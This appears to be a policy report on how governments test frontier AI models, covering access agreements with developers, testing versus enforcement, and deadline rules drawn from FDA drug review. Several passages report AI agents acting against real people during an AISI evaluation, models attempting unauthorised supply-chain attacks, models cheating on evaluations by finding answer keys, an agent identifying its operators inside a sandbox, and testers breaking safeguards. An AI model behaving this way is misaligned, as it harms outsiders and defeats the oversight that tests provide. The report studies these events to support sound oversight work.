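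British legal powers would have limited reach because most leading developers are based in the United States or China. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans* reports that the US government had blocked foreign testers from some new American models, and that AISI had only just resumed testing these models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon, in October. A British regulator could bar a model from the British market, but it could hardly make a company break an American order.

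### Private evaluators with state approval

Several American laws and bills assign testing to private independent verification organisations (IVOs). The IVO tests the model, a public authority decides who may be an IVO, and a regulator or court deals with companies that break the law. This gives a government testing without having to build an institute, but a weak approval process could approve evaluators who suit the developers.

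| Measure | Who approves the evaluators | Must developers be tested? | Status at the end of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 813 | The state's Government Operations Agency | No | Law since September 2026 |
| Illinois SB 315 | No named authority | Yes, every year from 2028, for large developers of advanced models | Law since July 2026 |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI | Yes, twice a year | Discussion draft of June 2026, which led to the FRONTIER AI Act |
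| FRONTIER AI Act | US Department of Commerce | Yes, every six months, for very large developers | Introduced in July 2026, with a revised text awaited |

California will approve evaluators but won't require developers to use them. Illinois will require audits by competent auditors who are financially independent of the developers, but Kalkar and colleagues found no authority in the law to approve those auditors. Connecticut offers an incentive instead. Its pilot programme allows up to five independent verification organisations (IVOs), and a company that passes verification can use the result as evidence in civil cases.

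California may assign testing and enforcement to different bodies. On 18 November Governor Gavin Newsom published recommendations that would require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment, and would let the state order an emergency shutdown, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Private evaluators would apply standards set by the state. The legislature would still have to turn the recommendations into law.

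Among the federal bills, the Great American AI Act draft would have CAISI, now CAISSI, license the IVOs, and the FRONTIER AI Act would have it develop evaluation standards. If it licensed IVOs, the centre would be regulating testers while still asking developers for voluntary access. An IVO that depended on the centre for its licence might also hesitate to contradict the centre's findings about a model.

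The bills' prospects are uncertain. As introduced, the FRONTIER AI Act would have stopped states from imposing new duties on developers in areas such as third-party audits, which could have undercut Illinois. On 19 November, Representative Lori Trahan, one of its sponsors, published a summary of a version that would keep stronger state laws, but the text was still unpublished a week later, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill Into House Democratic Leadership* (2026).

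Any bill that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), Crowell & Moring sees interest in AI safety laws from both parties but thinks divided government makes their scope and timing hard to predict. Democrats also disagree about who should lead. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), some incoming committee chairs oppose a special House panel on AI because it would reduce their authority.

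Two other bills would give the powers to government agencies. The American AI Security Act would have the National Security Agency test advanced models before release, and developers would generally have to carry out the agency's recommendations before deploying them. The bill's sponsor, Representative Josh Gottheimer, argues that private testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace the government, according to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*.

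The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after an incident. Defying an emergency order could bring penalties of up to $20 million a day. The bill's definition of an incident excludes red-teaming (simulated attacks) and other structured tests, and it covers only systems that companies offer to others. Broadband Breakfast points out that the 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began during an internal OpenAI test of an unreleased model. An enforcer that also tested models might have noticed this gap in coverage when the bill was drafted.

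### Whether testing alone mainly helps developers

Some critics think that testing without enforcement benefits developers more than the public. A dangerous finding obliges nobody to act, but the company can still point to the government's test as a sign of responsibility. They also argue that testing puts the burden of proof in the wrong place, because the institute has to show that a model is dangerous when the company should have to show that it is safe. Kalkar and colleagues quote a similar warning that evaluators are effectively "reviewing assertions with a stamp on them" if they see only what a developer chooses to show them.

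Supporters of testing reply that a safety law needs somebody to carry it out, and that legislators find it easier to make tests compulsory when experienced testers and workable methods already exist. For example, Harvey Wiley, the chief chemist at the US Department of Agriculture, began testing food preservatives on volunteers in 1902, when his bureau had little power over the food industry. In 1906, Congress passed a national food and drug law and assigned the bureau to examine suspect products. Wiley's work helped the law pass, although public anger about meat-packing plants probably mattered at least as much.

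Recent proposals give the reply some support. The British committee's plan relies on AISI's expertise, and the federal bills assign work to the American centre. But Britain still had no law on advanced AI three years after it founded AISI, and Illinois passed one without a testing institute of its own. Existing testers make a law easier to write, but they don't seem to make legislators much more willing to pass it.

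The criticism is most serious when an institute can't publish its findings. If developers can advertise that AISI tested a model but AISI can't disclose what it found, the developers get most of the benefit.

### Designs in between

One compromise is a single body with separate divisions, as at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The testing division would negotiate access and run the tests, and the enforcement division would decide whether to act. The divisions would need different managers and a written rule about which information could pass between them. A panel that had neither tested nor approved the model could hear appeals.

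Putting testers and enforcers in separate divisions of one agency saves money and lets the enforcers ask the testers for help. But developers can't see the barrier between the divisions and may not trust it. A hostile director could also disable both divisions at once, much as Russell Vought stopped most of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's work.

The alternative is to have separate bodies for testing and enforcement, and to require the tester to pass on certain findings. The Tony Blair Institute recommended that AISI have a mandate to share relevant information with regulators and the public while respecting trade secrets. It suggested the National Data Guardian, an independent adviser on English health data, as a possible model. The Guardian issues guidance but has no regulatory powers; the Information Commissioner's Office holds those.

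A mandate to share is weaker than a duty, because the tester can choose to stay quiet. A duty might work like this:

1. The law lists the findings that the tester must report, such as a model that gives substantial help with a biological weapon despite its safeguards.
2. The tester sends the full evidence to the enforcer within ten working days and tells the developer that it has done so.
3. The enforcer decides within a fixed time whether to act, and gives its reasons.
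4. If the enforcer does not reply in time, the tester may publish the fact that it made a report, without the dangerous details.

The publication right in the last step stops the enforcer from suppressing a finding. The enforcer needs a few technical staff and the power to order a second test, or it will have to rely entirely on the tester's findings.

A duty to report would bring back some of the disclosure problem, since developers would know that a bad enough result would reach the enforcer. The law could reduce this problem by letting the enforcer use information a company volunteers to order a test or delay a release, but not as evidence for a fine. A developer would then lose less by disclosing a weakness than by hiding it, if the penalties for hiding it were large and the second test had a real chance of finding it.

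## Negotiating the access agreement

A government evaluator needs access to a model before it can test it, regardless of who handles enforcement. In Britain and the United States, that access still depends on an agreement with the company. If the agreement is vague, the evaluator may have the right to test but be given little to test.

### What is public about the existing agreements

The U.S. AI Safety Institute signed its first two memoranda of understanding in August 2024, with OpenAI and Anthropic. The memoranda cover access to "major new models" before and after release, and joint research on measuring and reducing risks, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes them as not legally binding. A developer that broke one would risk harm to its reputation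 and its relations with the government, but probably not a claim for damages.

The centre later renegotiated both to reflect instructions from the commerce secretary and the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. It announced the renegotiation in May 2026, along with the new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. NIST described the new agreements as flexible enough to keep up with advances in AI. Cybersecurity Dive, a trade news site, noted that it was unclear what testing standards the centre would use.

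The AI Security Institute (AISI) announced a research memorandum with Google DeepMind in December 2025. In May 2026, according to its blog, it announced a partnership with Microsoft to test high-risk capabilities and safeguards and to help society withstand AI risks.

NIST has announced the 2024 memoranda, their renegotiated versions and the May 2026 agreements, but has not published their texts. AISI's terms for testing developers' models also appear to be unpublished. So outsiders can't tell how many days of testing any developer has promised, or whether any can block a report.

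### Ten clauses

| Clause | Developer's interest | Institute's interest | Sign of a bad term |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Leaving out minor updates | Testing any model that may bring new risks | The developer alone decides which models count |
| Notice and testing time | Launching on schedule | Finishing the tests while the developer can still act on them | A number of days with no minimum amount of use |
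| Reduced safeguards | Preventing a leak of a dangerous version | Learning what the model can do without its safeguards | Testers get only the public version |
| Technical information | Protecting trade secrets | Knowing where to look and how to read the results | The developer answers questions only if it chooses |
| Publication | Correcting errors and repairing faults first | Reporting unwelcome results | Publication needs the developer's consent |
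| Confidentiality | Controlling who sees its secrets | Sharing findings with other public bodies | The institute's own findings count as the developer's secrets |
| Security | Preventing theft, leaks and accidents | Keeping the tests realistic | The developer can stop any test by citing security, without giving details |
| Liability | Not paying for the institute's mistakes | Not paying for faults the developer hid | One side carries all the risk |
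| Use by enforcers | Knowing who may act on a result | Meeting its legal duties | A complete ban on sharing, or no mention of it |
| Exit and renewal | Leaving an arrangement that has become harmful | Not losing access halfway through a test | Either side can leave at once without a reason |

### Which models, and for how long

The phrase "major new models" is open to dispute. In October 2024 the AI Security Institute said it focused on systems likely to match or surpass the best existing models in general capabilities. This is a sensible use of a small staff, but before the tests a developer can always say that its model won't reach that level. Version numbers don't reliably show which models are major either. Mythos 5.1 sounds like a minor update to Mythos 5, yet Britain's lack of access to it became a political issue.

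A clearer rule would have the developer run a short set of agreed tests. The agreement would cover any model that scored well above the last one the institute tested. The institute would check the scores occasionally, since the developer would have a reason to report low ones.

The model may also change between the test and the launch. In 2025 AISI tested a pre-release snapshot of Anthropic's Opus 4.5, meaning a copy from one point in its development. An institute that tests a snapshot needs to know what the developer changed afterward and needs the right to repeat any tests those changes might affect.

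Open-weight models should be covered too, because nobody can recall them once they are released. The American review process finalised in August 2026 applies only to closed models, which stay under their developers' control, according to TechCentral.ie's *Trump admin to review ‘closed’ AI models before release* (2026). The British institute's founding remit also covers open-source systems.

The agreement also has to define "release". Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 only to approved partners, so a contract that counted back from a launch to the general public would have set no deadline for testing it. Counting back from the first use by anyone outside the company would have set one. The two sides might also count heavy use inside the company as release, since the Hugging Face breach began during an internal test.

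A June 2026 executive order called for a voluntary process in which developers would share models with the US government 30 days before wider release, according to *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. OpenAI executives said later that month that no such process existed yet. Thirty days' notice is still a reasonable opening request for an institute, because a government has already asked for it.

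But guaranteeing testers a set number of days is not enough. In 2026 AISI reported that letting an AI agent (a model that carries out tasks with software tools) use more computing changes its measured capability. A developer could therefore honour a 30-day clause and still cause the institute to underestimate the model by restricting how much the testers could run. If the tests need 10,000 hours of agent time, for example, they take a little over eight days with 50 agents running at once, but almost 42 days with ten.

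The agreement should state the minimum number of agents the institute can run at once, the total amount of use, and who pays for it. In return, the institute can offer to finish early when more testing would add little. AISI has published a tool, optstop, that ends a test once its estimate is precise or stable enough.

### What the testers receive

An institute needs the version customers will use so that it can test the safeguards themselves, as well as a version with reduced safeguards. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* reported that AISI had made 1.8 million attempts to break safeguards and carry out illicit tasks on 22 unnamed models. AISI found more than 62,000 harmful behaviours, and its testers got past the safeguards of every model.

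A developer's automatic monitoring treats 1.8 million such attempts as an attack, and may suspend the testers' accounts in the middle of a test unless the agreement exempts them from the usual rules against misuse. The developer can reasonably ask for a list of the exempt accounts and the right to watch for anyone else using them.

Technical information is harder to specify, because testers often don't know what to ask for until they see an odd result. In July 2026 AISI reported finding cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that finds the answer key can score well without the skill, and only a record of what it did will show this. The most useful record includes the text the model generates as it works through a problem. Developers often hide that text from customers because competitors could use it to train their own models. As a compromise, testers could read it on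 the developer's systems without taking copies.

Leading companies have already let AISI test the internal monitors they use to watch their own models, which an outsider with an ordinary customer account could not do. At a minimum, the agreement could require the developer to disclose its own test results and known weaknesses, and to name an engineer who will answer questions within a day or two.

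### Publication and confidentiality

When Raconteur counted 22 models that AISI had tested, AISI had published only two detailed evaluations. It has named more models since, including Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On 28 September 2026 it reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did. Such attacks tamper with software that other people rely on. AISI evidently has some freedom to publish, since OpenAI can't have welcomed that result, but outsiders can't tell what it has found and withheld.

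A developer has good reasons to see a report before publication. The testers may have made a mistake, revealed a trade secret or described an attack in too much detail. Giving the developer ten working days to comment would address most of these problems, as long as the institute decides what to change.

Computer security offers a precedent for disclosing faults that need repair. Someone who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its maker privately and publishes after a fixed period, often 90 days. In 2025, AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency, explored adapting this practice to AI safeguards. It will not transfer perfectly, because a developer can often repair a program completely but may only be able to make a model's safeguards harder to get around. In that case, the institute could publish how serious the weakness was and leave out the method for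 exploiting it.

Even a cautious agreement should let the institute disclose which version it tested and for how long. Otherwise a developer could advertise a two-day test of the public version as though the government had examined the model thoroughly.

Confidentiality rules should separate what the developer hands over from what the institute discovers. Source code and training methods are the developer's own secrets. But if a clause covers "all information relating to the model", it also covers the institute's findings, and the institute may need the developer's permission to tell its own government about a danger.

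The clause must also list the other bodies that may see each kind of information. In 2024 the American institute planned to work closely with its British partner when suggesting safety improvements to OpenAI and Anthropic, and it brings other US agencies into its tests. A developer might accept both arrangements but object to an unlimited list. The institute should not promise complete secrecy, because freedom of information laws may require it to release some documents. It can promise to warn the developer of a request and listen to its objections.

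### AISI's testing incident

Developers gained a strong argument for strict security terms in August 2026. During a routine cyber evaluation, the AI Security Institute (AISI) discovered that AI agents had taken "sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations", according to its *Incident Report*. AISI had given the agents access to the open internet and disabled some safety filters to see what they could do.

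AISI's technical report identified five factors that may have contributed to the incident, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons. One was that the safeguards Anthropic and OpenAI had built into their models had been disabled. Another was that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they must not do on the internet. AISI declared an incident, stopped the tests and quarantined the test environments. On 1 October it published an update on the security changes it had made and the work that remained. Later that month it published an investigation into why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

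Even an institute that knows a good deal about containing AI agents, as AISI did, can fail to contain them. In March AISI had published tests to measure whether agents could break out of the sealed environments that testers run them in. In April it reported that an agent inside one of its own environments had worked out AISI's name and the identity of a human operator, despite countermeasures.

A developer could respond by refusing to supply versions without safeguards, or by insisting that the agents have no internet access. Both would make an accident less likely, but they would also make the tests less informative about what a criminal could do with the model. The agreement could instead require:

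- written limits on what the agents may do, which the testers also include in the agents' instructions;
- internet access only to addresses that both sides have approved, unless they agree to a wider test;
- a person watching the riskiest tests as they run, with the ability to stop them;
- notice to the other side within 24 hours of any serious incident.

The developer should have to give notice too. OpenAI and Anthropic have also disclosed rogue behaviour by their agents, and an institute using the same model needs to hear about such behaviour quickly.

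Liability is hard to assign because both sides may have contributed to the harm. If an agent damages a hospital's computers during a test, the institute may have chosen unsafe settings, and the developer may have known that the model tended to ignore instructions. A fair starting point is to make the institute liable for its test environment and the developer liable for weaknesses it knew about and did not disclose. Neither should have to accept unlimited liability, and American agencies generally can't, because the Antideficiency Act stops them from committing money that Congress has not provided. The agreement also needs to let injured outsiders make a claim without first proving which party was at fault.

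### Who may act on a finding

Even when an evaluator has no enforcement powers, developers negotiating with it have to consider who else in the government might use its results. There is no public evidence that a test by the American centre led to the export controls on Anthropic's models, but a developer would be unwise to assume that a test could never lead to such controls. The administration's new AI task force added to the pressure on 9 October by saying that developers must report security incidents involving their models, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026).

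An agreement should list the findings that the institute will pass on and the authorities that will receive them. It should also state that later laws override its promises of secrecy. Infosecurity Magazine reported that ministers plan to use the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to require reports of serious AI incidents and near misses, which gives British developers and their foreign competitors a practical reason to want this settled. If the agreement did not cover this, the two sides would have to argue about it after a bad result, when they would be least likely to agree.

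### Exit and renewal

The 2024 memoranda survived a change of president, but only after renegotiation. Axios quoted a government spokesperson who called the partnerships with OpenAI and Anthropic "ongoing" under updated memoranda. Flexible terms probably made renegotiation easier, but they also leave an institute with less to rely on when a developer or a minister wants to change what the institute does.

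A notice period of about 90 days would stop a developer from ending the agreement immediately because it disliked a draft report. The institute should be able to finish any test it has already begun. Some duties should continue after the agreement ends, including protecting secrets, deleting copies of the model and allowing publication of completed work.

The best time to renew the agreement is soon after a model launch. If it expires a month before the next model is due, the institute has to negotiate its general terms while worrying about losing the chance to test that model.

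### The 2026 dispute over British access

AISI had tested Mythos and Fable before their release, but the US export controls of June 2026 led Anthropic to withdraw both models, Gold reported for CNN in *White House asks OpenAI to limit its next model release*.

Later in June the White House asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved partners. It was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a launch in advance, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access* cites a CNBC report that the companies now needed approval for their lists of early partners. The White House called participation voluntary, but CNBC's sources disagreed.

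Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without giving it to AISI. This was the first time the institute had been left out of pre-release tests of Anthropic's models, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that Anthropic had made clear that nobody outside the United States had access to the model. AISI did test GPT-6 Astra before its public release, and de Zoete cited this as evidence that the institute's relationships with developers still worked (Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models*).

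On 24 September Politico reported that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from AISI until the US government had tested them. A British official confirmed the report to Bloomberg the next day (Stan 2026, *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*). The request came from the Office of the National Cyber Director, which advises the president on cyber security. A senior American official said the aim was to secure US systems before partners received the models, and that this was the policy for every new frontier model.

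The Telegraph reported on 11 October that the White House had reversed the request. The next day Narayan, the AI minister, confirmed that AISI was testing the latest models. According to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, the Telegraph credited his lobbying, while Narayan credited a recent summit with King Charles III for bringing ministers and technology executives together. Asked whether the access would last, he said a country relying on others' technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

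Cavanaugh and Camilleri count 17 days before access was restored, which is the time between the two newspaper reports. Counting from the launch of Mythos 5.1 gives 40 days. The extent of the loss is also uncertain. The Indian Express noted that ministers never confirmed that AISI had lost access to anything beyond that model.

### A veto from another government

Anthropic may well have wanted AISI to test Mythos 5.1. In its launch announcement, it said it was working with the US government to give more domestic and international partners access as quickly as possible. But Bloomberg reported that Anthropic gave AISI no explanation, and companies seldom say publicly that they would rather avoid a test. AISI's own incident had become public only weeks earlier and might have made Anthropic more cautious, but there is no direct evidence that it did, and the restriction applied to every organisation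 outside the United States.

The case still shows that a deal may need the consent of a government that is not a party to it. In the earlier invented example, access created 60 units of value and the developer gave up 20 by waiting for the testers, which left a gain of 40 to share. If the developer would lose 50 units by defying the White House, an agreement would leave the two sides 10 units worse off in total, and no division of the benefits could make both willing to sign.

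The guaranteed budget does not affect this result, because the institute receives it either way. AISI's comparatively large budget did not prevent the White House's request. The money may have helped indirectly, by paying for expertise that the Americans did not want to lose, but the public accounts of the reversal mention only diplomacy.

The April 2024 agreement between AISI and its American counterpart, which covered joint tests and sharing access to models, was not enough either. The two institutes were still working together in July 2026, when they published a joint assessment of the Chinese model Kimi K3. But the request came from a part of the US government that the American centre does not control. Britain would need a commitment from the White House, which a later president could withdraw.

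An access agreement can't overrule a foreign government, but it can limit the effect on testing. The developer could promise to tell the institute promptly when a government asks it to withhold a model, unless the law forbids telling them. The testing period should start when the testers get access. Otherwise, if a developer set aside 30 days for testing before launch and the American review took 25, AISI would have only five days left, and the developer would still have kept its promise.

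### Where developers can go instead

A developer that fails to reach a deal with one institute can still use private testers or its own staff, or ask another government to test its model. The American centre can offer classified expertise and, since 2026, some protection against trouble with the White House. AISI can't offer an American company the same protection.

Two announcements in September 2026 gave the companies further options. On 12 September, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic, in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, to accepting embedded evaluators, outside testers who work within the company. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same, according to the news agency ANI. These testers could follow a model throughout its development, which would be better than a few weeks of access at the end. But a company that chooses the testers and decides what they may publish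 has much of the control that polluting plants in Gujarat had over their auditors.

On 29 September President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee at each company, as Forbes and the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court. Auditing whether a company follows its own safety procedures is also a different job from testing whether a model can help build a weapon.

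These alternatives weaken an institute's bargaining position most when it offers only general technical skill. An evaluator working inside one company can't easily test against classified information or compare several companies' models.

### What an institute can do without a deal

The institute's main alternative is to test models that anyone can use. In July 2026 AISI reported that two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, performed about as well on cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. The gap had been six to ten months through most of 2025. An institute denied access by every closed developer could therefore still study roughly what the best models could do half a year earlier, at least on cyber tasks.

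The institute could also buy access to closed models as a customer after their release. Testing them this way would reveal faults in the safeguards that users face, and the developer could still repair those faults. But it would reveal less about the models' underlying capabilities, and the institute would have to follow the company's terms of use.

Buying access works least well for the models that are most important to test. Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to approved organisations, so AISI could not simply open an account. When a government or developer thinks a model is too dangerous for general release, an institute without an agreement may get no access to it.

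Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that AISI rely less on early access, help British testing firms become trusted suppliers, and do more research on verification, or checking that AI systems and their developers comply with rules. AISI could build on Inspect, its free testing software, which several other national institutes and independent evaluators already use, including some in the United States. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against spreading AISI's technical staff too thinly. Supporting an industry would also require a wider mandate from ministers.

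That work would make AISI useful even when a developer refused to cooperate, so AISI could turn down a poor agreement slightly more easily. But ministers could not learn from it whether an unreleased model was dangerous. An institute should therefore keep enough staff free to test open-weight and newly released models during a dispute, and publish what it finds. Developers would then know that refusing early access might only delay an unfavourable report until after launch, when customers would also read it.

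## Making both sides want to settle: deadlines, default rules and penalties

The prospect of an unwelcome report after launch gives a developer some reason to grant early access. Governments have stronger ways to bring about an agreement, each of which makes delay or failure to agree worse for one side. The effect on the terms depends on which side faces that pressure.

| Device | What it changes | Whom it presses | Main risk |
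|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline with automatic release | The institute loses its chance to test before launch | The institute | The developer delays access |
| Deadline with release barred | The developer loses sales until the test is over | The developer | The institute stalls |
| Backstop power | The developer may have to give access anyway | The developer | An order comes after the launch |
| Final-offer arbitration | An arbitrator imposes one side's proposal | Both, and most of all the side that asks for too much | A bad clause wins as part of a package |
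| Standard contract terms | Talks are shorter and special terms harder to get | Both | The standard is too low |
| Public notice of refusals | Refusing costs reputation | The developer | Customers may not care |
| Government purchasing conditions | Refusing costs government sales | Developers that sell to government | The government loses a useful product |
| Share of budget at risk | The institute loses money if it misses a target | The institute | Weak terms or rushed tests |

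### Default release and default hold

A default rule determines whether a company can release a model if the two sides haven't reached an agreement, or the testers haven't reached a finding, by a deadline. The rule can either allow the release or block it, and American drug law has used both defaults. Under a 1938 law, a company could sell a new drug 60 days after applying unless the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) objected. In September 1960 the FDA gave Frances Kelsey, a newly hired medical officer, an application for thalidomide, a sedative already on sale in Europe. She kept finding the application incomplete, and each time the company resubmitted it, the 60 days began again. In late 1961 doctors linked the drug to severe birth defects. Congress reversed the default in 1962, and companies have since needed the FDA's approval before selling a new drug.

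Kelsey could keep thalidomide off the market because the law let her restart the review period. Under automatic release, a developer could gain by delaying an AI institute that lacked that power. Suppose a model may go on sale 30 days after the developer notifies the institute, and a full test takes 20 days. The test has a 10% chance of finding a fault whose discovery would lose the developer 50 units, so the developer's expected loss is 5 units. If the developer supplies the model on day 25, the testers have only five days, and their chance of finding the fault might fall to 3%. The expected loss would then be 1.5 units. The developer gains 3.5 units by waiting, less whatever it would have gained from learning of the fault early, and it can blame the delay on its lawyers. Kalkar and colleagues report that private evaluators already complain of short testing times.

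If the law instead bars release until the institute has finished, and the developer loses 1 unit for each day of delay, the developer will supply the model on the first day. But an institute with guaranteed funding loses little by waiting. It could demand something the test doesn't require, such as details of the developer's future products, and wait for the developer to agree. A developer facing 30 days of delay would concede anything worth less than 30 units to avoid it. Even honest officials have a reason to ask for one more test, because people will blame them for a dangerous release but seldom for a late one.

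A short extension decided by a third party deals with both problems. The law could bar release for 30 days and then allow it, unless a judge or a small expert panel granted a single extension of up to 15 days. The judge or panel would decide who had caused the delay and how much time the remaining tests needed. They would not have to judge whether the model was safe, so they could answer within a day or two.

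If a developer supplied the model on day 25 and the panel had an 80% chance of granting the extension, the developer would lose 12 units on average from the later launch and save only 0.7 from the chance of a shorter test. The institute's threat to request an unjustified extension would also be weaker. If the panel granted one in five such requests, the developer would lose 3 units on average from each request.

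| What happens on day 30 | Developer's result from supplying the model 25 days late | What the institute can cost the developer by stalling |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic release | Gains 3.5 | Nothing |
| Release stays barred | Loses 25 | 1 unit a day, without limit |
| Release, unless a panel grants 15 more days | Loses 11.3 | 3 on average |

The panel has to refuse some requests for this to work. If it granted all of them, the deadline would simply become 45 days.

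### The US drug-review bargain

Drug review offers the best evidence on how deadlines affect a public body that tests products. In the late 1980s the FDA took a median of 29 months to approve a new drug, according to *Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA)*, a report for Congress (Dabrowska and Thaul, 2018). The agency estimated that each month of delay cost a manufacturer $10 million on average. For over 20 years it had wanted to charge fees to hire more reviewers, but drug companies expected the money to go to the Treasury instead.

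The FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, won drug companies' support for user fees by accepting two conditions. The agency would commit to target times for its reviews, and the fees would add to its funding from Congress, not replace it. Congress passed the Prescription Drug User Fee Act on that basis in 1992.

The targets started low, which gave the agency time to hire. FDA's *APPENDIX A*, a list of its first goals, includes an interim goal for 1994 of acting on 55% of complete applications on time. The target later rose to 90%. Either an approval or a refusal met the goal. The agency at first had 12 months for a standard drug and six for a priority drug, one that promised a significant improvement on existing treatments. In 1997 the standard time fell to ten months.

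No law requires the FDA to meet its drug review deadlines, and a drug does not go on sale automatically when the agency misses one, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* points out. The pressure to meet them comes from the budget, since fees from drug companies supplied 65% of the money for the FDA's human drugs programme in fiscal year 2016. Congress has to renew those fees every five years, so missing the deadlines could put tens of millions of dollars at risk, according to Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*.

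Before each renewal of the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA), the FDA negotiates new goals with the companies whose drugs it reviews. The current law expires in September 2027. Orelli (2026) reported in *BIO 2026* that the talks on its successor took 127 sessions. The FDA must send the result to Congress by 15 January 2027, according to Akin Gump's *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*.

The companies have used these talks to change policies that have little to do with review times. The FDA had proposed a $10 million penalty for companies that ran their first human trials abroad. By April 2026 the industry had turned this into a $2 million fee reduction for trials in the United States, according to BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026). The version published in August would halve the application fee for a drug with at least one early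 trial in the country.

The FDA negotiates knowing that it could lose most of its drug-review income if the fees lapsed. Drug companies also want to avoid a lapse, because reviewers would leave and reviews would slow down. Dabrowska and Thaul report that many members of Congress consider renewal must-pass legislation. An AI institute that relied on renewable fees would have less protection if developers could launch models without involving it.

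The average drug review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News. The agency gained money and deadlines at the same time, so the improvement can't be credited to the deadlines alone. *Approval Times for New Drugs* (Carpenter, Chernew and colleagues, 2003) attributed it mainly to larger staff, whether funded by fees or taxes.

### Drugs approved just before the deadline

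Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn (2008), in *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems*, compared new drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with similar drugs approved at other times. In the results as first published, the deadline approvals had 5.5 times the odds of a later safety withdrawal (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 27.8) and 4.4 times the odds of a new black-box warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label. The withdrawal estimate was very imprecise because withdrawals are rare.

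FDA officials disputed the study in a letter to the same journal that July, pointing to errors in its data. Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn corrected the data and stood by their main conclusion. People still cite the original odds, but they are not the final result.

In a 2012 follow-up with more data, Carpenter and colleagues first looked at when the FDA approved 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. Under the six-month deadline, a priority drug still under review was about eight times as likely to win approval in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the approval rate had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. For standard drugs, approvals clustered in the twelfth month while the deadline was 12 months, and in the tenth after Congress shortened it to ten. Before 1993, when there were no deadlines, approvals didn't peak in either month.

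Among 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007, the odds of a new black-box warning were 3.3 times as high for drugs approved in the two months before a deadline as for other drugs, and the odds of a safety withdrawal were 6.9 times as high. The standard error on the withdrawal estimate implies a range from about 1.5 to 32. Drugs approved just before a deadline also had more safety alerts.

Carpenter and colleagues suspect that the FDA cut short the last stage of its reviews, when it consults outside experts and writes the label. In a 2003 survey by government inspectors, FDA staff complained of a rush to finish labels. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee. Those approved just before a deadline may have gone before one even less often, but the difference was statistically significant in only one of two analyses.

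The effect on timing is convincing because the peak moved when the deadline did. The effect on safety is less certain. Reviewers may use all the available time on doubtful applications, and those drugs may turn out worse later whatever the deadline. Carpenter and colleagues tried to allow for this by matching drugs with similar characteristics, but acknowledged that matching can't remove every hidden difference. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli replied in *Time Enough for Safety* that the data set still contained clear errors and the analysis left out obvious confounding factors. After they made corrections, the link to safety problems was neither robust nor statistically significant. Lanthier and Nardinelli had signed the FDA's letter in 2008, so they, like Carpenter, had a position to defend.

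Faster drug approval may have been worthwhile even if it was riskier. In *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) estimated that it saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life, while at most about 56,000 were lost through drugs that were later withdrawn. An AI institute shouldn't assume a similar balance, because few model launches save lives so directly.

*The Downside of Deadlines* (Carpenter and Grimmer, 2009) also gives a theoretical reason to expect mistakes near a deadline. It models a regulator that watches evidence about a product accumulate, including occasional reports of harm, and approves the product once waiting to learn more is no longer worthwhile. A bonus for meeting a deadline makes the regulator willing to approve on weaker evidence. The larger the bonus, the more often the regulator approves a product it should have refused, and the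 error rate can rise much faster than the bonus. Deadlines can also make review times shorter on average but less predictable.

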